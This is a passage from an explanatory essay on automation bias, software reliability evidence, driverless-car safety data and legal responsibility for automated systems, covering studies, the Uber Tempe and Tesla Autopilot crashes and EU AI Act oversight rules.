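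This aversion and its apparent opposite, automation bias, can both arise when people judge a machine by the errors they happen to notice, as the forecasters and the students in the flight simulator did. The forecasters saw the model's errors directly, but the students could find the computer's errors only by checking the instruments, which they often didn't do.

In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who could not adjust its forecasts. A little control thus made people more willing to rely on a model that forecast better than they did. This supports soft limits without assuming that operators make good corrections, although the participants were lay people with only a small bonus at stake.

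### Advice from AI

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published up to mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems, and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. People seem to have judged the AI's advice well mainly in tasks they were already good at, which is a problem for laws that rely on a person to correct a more accurate machine.

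Experts are also vulnerable to wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

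Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave written cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors were free to ignore the advice they received from a language model. For some of them, that advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases. This group's diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for doctors who received advice without the errors.

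Results from real clinics are better. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. A language model reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians made the decisions. Those with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. An AI system marked suspicious areas on each scan and decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists working this way found 29 per cent more cancers than pairs working without AI, with a similar rate of false alarms.

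These two studies tested clinicians and machines working together on ordinary patients, and the machine's advice would have been right for most of them. Neither shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the machine. The experiments with planted errors show what happens when the advice is wrong, but they make wrong advice much more common than it would be in a clinic.

New evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. They may have lost some skill within months. But the study was not randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could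 explain part of the fall.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Researchers often say that people should rely on AI "appropriately", which usually means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but they disagree about how to score this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found three competing views of what it means. Two of the views had ten studies each, and the third had two.

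Suppose two doctors each diagnose 100 patients, see a program's advice, and then give a final answer. Each doctor initially diagnoses 70 patients correctly, and the program diagnoses 90 correctly. The doctor and the program are both right in 65 cases and both wrong in five. Only the program is right in 25 cases, and only the doctor is right in the other five. One doctor then accepts all the advice, and the other chooses when to accept it.

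| | Accepts all advice | Chooses when to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected by good advice | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Right first answers kept despite bad advice | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final answers right | 90 | 84 |

If researchers average the first two rows as percentages, the second doctor scores 70 per cent and the first only 50, even though the first doctor's patients receive more correct diagnoses. A study that reports only agreement with the program is also flawed, because the doctors would have agreed with it in many cases without seeing the advice.

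Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing people's decisions with the best possible ones given the available information. If the doctors had no way to tell good advice from bad, their best policy would be to accept all of it, and calling the resulting errors over-reliance would be unfair. If their own knowledge let them tell the two apart perfectly, they could get 95 answers right, and the first doctor's problem would be that he ignores what he knows.

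Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that all such scores assume a fixed set of options and a known right answer. They give the example of a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path, is caught in a storm without shelter, and gets hurt. The hiker should perhaps have asked whether to wait or turn back. They accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems. Much cockpit automation deals with such problems, but an emergency can change the problem. On Flight 1549, someone scoring the captain's reliance on the computers would first have to decide how hard a touchdown was acceptable in exchange for protection against a stall.

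Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Most also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, which makes reliance easier to measure but may lead people to think more independently than they would at work. The studies' tests of methods for improving reliance produced seven positive results, five negative results and six that showed no explicit effect.

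### Training, practice and displays of confidence

One remedy is to let operators see the machine fail during training. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment on crews, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors, where they miss an event the machine doesn't report and so have no instruction to doubt.

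Pilots seem to handle unexpected failures better when they have trained with unexpected ones. Airline pilots usually know which emergencies they will face in a simulator session. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 pilots practise handling control problems. Half the pilots practised them in a predictable order, while the other half faced varied, unpredictable failures. The second group did better in a later surprise test. But instructors can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training in general strategies. She found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then expect them "to provide intelligence".

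Another remedy is manual practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues briefly returned a monitoring task to manual control, and participants detected failures better after the automation resumed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get few chances to land, generally flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

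Manual practice may not cover the skills that automation weakens most. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the controls and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. An hour of hand-flying in clear weather would do little for those skills. More training can also add to the problem. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to the field's standard remedies, including training, procedures and design.

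A machine can also display a confidence level with its advice. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence level as it changed. The pilots who saw the confidence level had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. An operator needs this kind of information about the case at hand to decide whether to overrule a machine.

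The benefit is less clear for lay people using AI. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked online participants to predict people's incomes with help from an AI system. Showing participants the system's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to do better when its confidence was low. In 2025, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three ways of presenting a language model's advice to 400 online participants. All three reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but generally did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Displaying confidence also helps only if that confidence is justified. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers treated a false angle-of-attack reading as valid, so a display based on the same check would have shown high confidence just before the nose went down.

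## Whether a machine can be shown to be reliable enough

If operators miss many of a machine's errors, somebody has to show before it enters service that it will make very few. In aviation, the usual target for the most severe failures is about one per billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing, so regulators also accept other kinds of evidence, which are harder to quantify.

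### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a target probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less for a "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

British regulators arrived at this figure while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10 per cent of these came from the aircraft's systems. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

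(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe. The number is less strict than it looks, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure with this probability has about a 10 per cent chance of happening once, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

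To get approval, manufacturers need a good calculation and must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The number is meant for failures that engineers can treat statistically, such as broken parts. Software, by contrast, fails in situations that its makers handled wrongly, and they usually don't know which situations those are.

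### What testing can show

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a machine with rate *r* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

*e*⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a machine's failure rate is below *r* per hour takes about 3/*r* hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7/*r* hours. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test.

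Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much longer a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, the chance that a program with *t* failure-free hours will survive another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. A tester with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favourable assumption, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. A tester who concludes after 1,000 hours that a program will probably last a million must have more or less believed it beforehand.

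Finding and fixing errors doesn't close the gap, because the common errors turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold when testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, as the A320 elevator computer's update apparently did.

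In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from the errors already fixed. They used data from six programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the same pace. Even for the best of the six, finding the last error that had to be fixed to meet the reliability target would take more than 40,000 years.

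They found a partial way around the problem. If a program has to respond only once a day and a tester can try each response in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 1.3 years. This could help with equipment that rarely acts, but flight controls respond at least ten times a second. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

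Statistical prediction is more useful for modest reliability targets. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) argued that it could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software when combined with a risk analysis and a rule for when to stop testing.

### Process and proof

Regulators mostly judge airliner software by how its makers developed it. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires more checks as the consequences of a failure get worse. Software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. For example, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

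DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that existing prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected to an earlier version of this reasoning because, in their view, regulators were asking for a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody could prove that software met it, and then accepting inadequate evidence.

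A good record could in principle justify trusting a development process. If the process has produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes the chance is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next program will miss the target. Few makers could demonstrate even ten successes, since each takes years of service to confirm. Airliner software has a good safety record overall, which suggests that its development process works. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices increase the chance that a program will be reliable enough.

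Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only a sample. NASA engineers argued that makers of life-critical systems must use proof because no one can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. It has been used successfully, for example, on line 14 of the Paris Metro, where driverless trains have run since 1998 on software whose makers proved that the safety-critical code matched its formal specification.

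But a proof can contain mistakes and, as Smith argued, it can't show that the specification fits the world. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to use proof without treating it as infallible. A complex system does the main job, and beside it runs a second system simple enough that it may contain no errors at all. Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and assessors see one chance in 1,000 that the simple one has any flaw. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

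1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Engineers can feasibly gather enough evidence to support both numbers, but the calculation assumes that no mistake in the specification causes both systems to fail. This approach suits an emergency shutdown better than flight controls, because the command to stop a reactor is simpler than landing an aircraft. Similarly, under British nuclear guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed greater reliability had to add a separate safeguard.

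### Versions that fail together

Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Airbus uses different programs in different flight computers partly for this reason.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually good, failing on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail, about ten times as many as independence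 predicted.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. In Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, the researchers also found that quite different mistakes could cause failures on the same inputs, because some cases were simply harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 5 per cent of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.05 per cent of all inputs. Independence would have two versions fail together on one input in four million, but they actually do so on

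0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 40,000.

So joint failures are 100 times as common as expected, even if the two teams never spoke to each other.

The experiment used students and a single problem, and it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence of some gain over a single version, but the size of the gain is hard to determine. Butler and Finelli point out that two versions could fail together once in ten million hours and still show no joint failure in a century of testing. Anyone who then assumed the versions fail independently could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

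Cost also used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. But versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions from different people.

### Driverless cars

Road vehicles kill people often enough for statistics to be more useful. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American road crashes had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With 95 per cent confidence and no deaths, the formula for testing gives

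3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers of self-driving cars could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take some 8.8 billion miles.

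The best evidence so far comes from cars already in service. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas up to June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes involving human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
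|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the implied counts of 3, 80 and 183 crashes, with the human rates taken as exact. They account for chance variation in those counts but not for bias in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers fail to report. It does not adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. The top row excludes serious crashes for which Waymo has no police report yet. Adding two such crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

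Waymo employees led the peer-reviewed papers behind the method, so the comparison isn't independent. But the company must report these crashes to the federal safety regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Outside analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars haven't driven far enough to settle whether they kill fewer people.

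Koopman's point still holds. Waymo has almost reached 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its cars. News reports did not blame the Waymo car for either death. With two deaths, the data can rule out only death rates above about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The evidence for fewer injuries is strong enough that only a very large hidden bias could overturn it, but there is no such evidence yet for fewer deaths.

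The miles also come from many versions of the software. Adding them together assumes that newer versions are at least as safe as older ones, which is likely but not certain.

### A fleet that stops at once

A rate per mile gives little information about events that affect many cars together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road, adding to the congestion.

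Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The city was concerned about the cars that were stuck, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the roads immediately. Waymo suspended the service that evening and later changed its software to account for power failures.

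The two accounts are compatible. Most crossings probably went well, but the same cautious rule caused trouble for many cars at once, when the city needed clear roads. A car waiting for help on an ordinary day inconveniences a few drivers, but hundreds of waiting cars can hold up fire engines and ambulances. None of this would appear in a table of injury crashes unless someone was hurt in a collision.

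### Evidence for learned systems

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but not for the millions of numbers the network has learned from data.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence holds machine-learning systems to the existing safety rules and creates no separate standard for them. The agency wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward.

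In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, building on a concept paper from 2024. Under the concept paper, makers would define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would keep the test data separate from the training data, show that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output, check the finished system again on the hardware that will run it, and monitor it in service. The paper covers systems that assist or work with a person, and excludes any that continue learning in use.

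These requirements address known weaknesses, such as the misleading hospital records behind the pneumonia system, but they do not remove the limits of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misreads fewer than one runway image in 100,000, a maker needs about 300,000 correct readings in a row. The images must also be independent, and successive frames from one approach are not, because they are nearly identical. For some small networks, mathematical proof is possible. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks intended to help drones avoid collisions, and found that one network lacked a property it should have had. Nobody can yet define "recognises every runway" precisely enough to prove it, so proof can cover only part of what a runway-recognition system does.

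### How reliable operators are

Operators rarely face a comparable test. An airline pilot typically flies simulator checks every six months. If he handles an engine failure correctly ten times in a row, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident only that his error rate is below 26 per cent. The pilot also knows that he is in a simulator, so he may perform differently in a real emergency.

The nuclear industry has tried to estimate how often its operators fail. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that a control-room team would fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes in one case in 10, and within 30 minutes in one in 1,000. These estimates came largely from expert judgment. When researchers later compared several methods of estimating operator error with the performance of real crews in a Norwegian simulator, the methods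 often gave very different predictions for the same task.

Road data are far better, but they describe the average driver. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. A machine that is safer than the average driver might not be safer than a careful one, who would then have a fair reason to object if it overruled him.

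The reliability figures for machines also depend partly on guesses about operators. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer may count on the crew to deal with a failure if this takes no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing made such a guess about how quickly pilots would counter MCAS. Congress has since told the FAA to make manufacturers document the response times they assume, and under the new guidance, those times should be consistent with experience in service.

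A machine doesn't have to meet the one-in-a-billion target to handle a particular emergency better than a person. If pilots mishandle that emergency once in 100 times, about 300 successful trials in realistic conditions would be good evidence that the machine does better, and a simulator could run them in days. It is much harder to show that the machine won't act when there is no emergency. Suppose the emergency arises once in a million flight hours. Pilots then lose one aircraft per 100 million hours, so the machine is worth having only if its false activations destroy fewer aircraft than that. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million flight hours without a crash. The pilots of Flight 72 and of the two 737 MAXs that crashed were dealing with false activations.

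## Whether responsibility follows authority

Most people accept that people should not be held responsible for what they could not control. To have control in this sense, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between reasonable alternatives. An operator can lack the knowledge or the choice. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and the captain of Flight 1549 could not raise the nose any further.

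Both sides appeal to the principle that responsibility and authority should go together. Billings used it to argue for operator authority. Supporters of machine authority can reply that if the machine has final authority, its makers should be liable for its mistakes. Either arrangement satisfies the principle, but giving the machine final authority while blaming the operator does not.

### The responsibility gap

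In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody to hold responsible. He explains that people normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by stating in the manual what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

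Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's staff did not give the command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

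The main reply is that makers and employers control the risk even when they can't predict the particular failure. The lift company decides whether the system may learn in service and could add a fixed rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. He also dismisses statistics about a machine's general performance because they don't guarantee that it will avoid a particular error.

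The law often holds people liable for risks they do not fully control. An employer usually has to pay for a delivery driver's negligence at work, though it does not control how the driver steers. Manufacturers can owe compensation for a defective product even if they took all reasonable care. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, extends this rule to software. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it was defective.

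This reply deals with compensation better than with blame, and Matthias mostly treats the two together. Suppose a maker tests a learned system thoroughly, and it still kills someone in a way nobody could have anticipated. The maker can pay the family, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Matthias accepts this outcome for ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost and blames nobody. A bereaved family may find it harder than a space agency to accept that nobody is to blame.

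### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. She compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when he takes the blame for a system he barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

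Elish distinguishes this kind of blame from ordinary scapegoating because it can result from how people define the system, even if no one intends it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to take over properly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot counts as having failed. US law also names the pilot in command as the final authority, and Elish observes that responsibility has stayed with the pilot while control has spread to many others.

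Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. Within two weeks of the nuclear accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on human error. It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. After Flight 447, American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the speed probes were prone to icing and had begun to replace them.

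Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 overdoses became public, the *New York Times* attributed them to a "computer mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that this was partly because the radiotherapy technicians had almost no way to know anything had gone wrong.

Elish relies on a few well-chosen cases and headlines, which don't show how often the nearest human gets too much blame. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her claim that people misattributed responsibility requires some idea of the operators' proper share, and she offers no way to work it out. The concept is more useful as a reason to look at the managers and makers before settling on operator error.

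### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account of the last seconds:

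1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and each time the classification changed it ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.
2. It recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over.
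3. When that second ended, it was too late to prevent the crash. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it relied on Vasquez.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

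Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed contributing failures by Uber. The company's test division had no safety department and rarely used its in-car cameras to check whether operators were watching the road. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped paying attention. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

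The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

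Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had control over her own conduct, since Uber banned phone use at the wheel and she could have put the phone away. But Uber controlled how much depended on her attention. It employed 254 operators in Tempe. Suppose that 100 of them work on a given day, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming badly distracted. The chance that at least one does so is

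1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It is reasonable to require each operator to stay off the phone, but a company running such tests should expect that somebody eventually won't. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It could have taken at least the first precaution before the crash, because it had used two operators until a few months earlier.

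The NTSB's findings and the criminal outcome differ partly because investigations and prosecutions have different purposes. The NTSB looks for everything that could prevent another crash and by law does not assign blame. A prosecutor has to prove a specific offence beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier against one person with a phone than against a company whose failures were spread over many decisions. This explains why only Vasquez faced charges, but it doesn't show that she was the only one at fault.

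### The Autopilot verdict

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

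In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its share of that sum plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

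McGee had settled separately with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. McGee admitted he had been distracted. According to Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses to law firms, he had also pressed the accelerator to go above the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking. The plaintiffs argued that the system was defective and that Tesla's claims about it, including the name "Autopilot", had misled him. If they are right, Tesla was partly responsible for McGee's excessive reliance on the system, even though he was free to watch the road.

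In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. In September the victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough evidence (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

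McGee and Vasquez had both looked away from the road because of a phone, in cars that would not reliably stop by themselves. The jury gave McGee the larger share of the fault but still held Tesla partly responsible. Matthias's argument doesn't fully apply to either crash, because engineers had deliberately made the decisions that mattered, such as holding back the braking or letting the accelerator cancel it.

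### How people judge machines

Juries, journalists and voters may apply different standards to machines and people. César Hidalgo and colleagues tested this in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), using more than 80 short scenarios and about 6,000 American participants. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one version and asked them, for example, how harmful and how morally wrong the action was. Since nobody saw both versions, participants could not adjust their answers to look consistent.

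In one scenario, a tsunami threatens a town, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the people for certain and trying to save everyone with an even chance of success. The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails. Participants judged this decision more harshly when the algorithm made it, apparently because they gave the politician credit for good intentions.

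Participants generally judged machines more harshly than people in scenarios involving accidents and physical harm, but tended to judge people more harshly for unfairness, such as discrimination in hiring. The researchers suggest that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and other people more by their intentions. In some scenarios about creative work, using an algorithm led participants to place more responsibility on people higher up in the organisation.

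People judge a machine that hurts someone more harshly than a person who does the same, but these results don't contradict Elish. Each scenario compares a machine acting alone with a person acting alone, while a moral crumple zone requires both to be involved. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied shared control by asking people about crashes that a car's human driver and its automated system could each have prevented. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the human more than the machine. This supports Elish's suspicion, at least for short descriptions of imaginary crashes, and it is relevant to Tempe, where both made a mistake.

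### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally;
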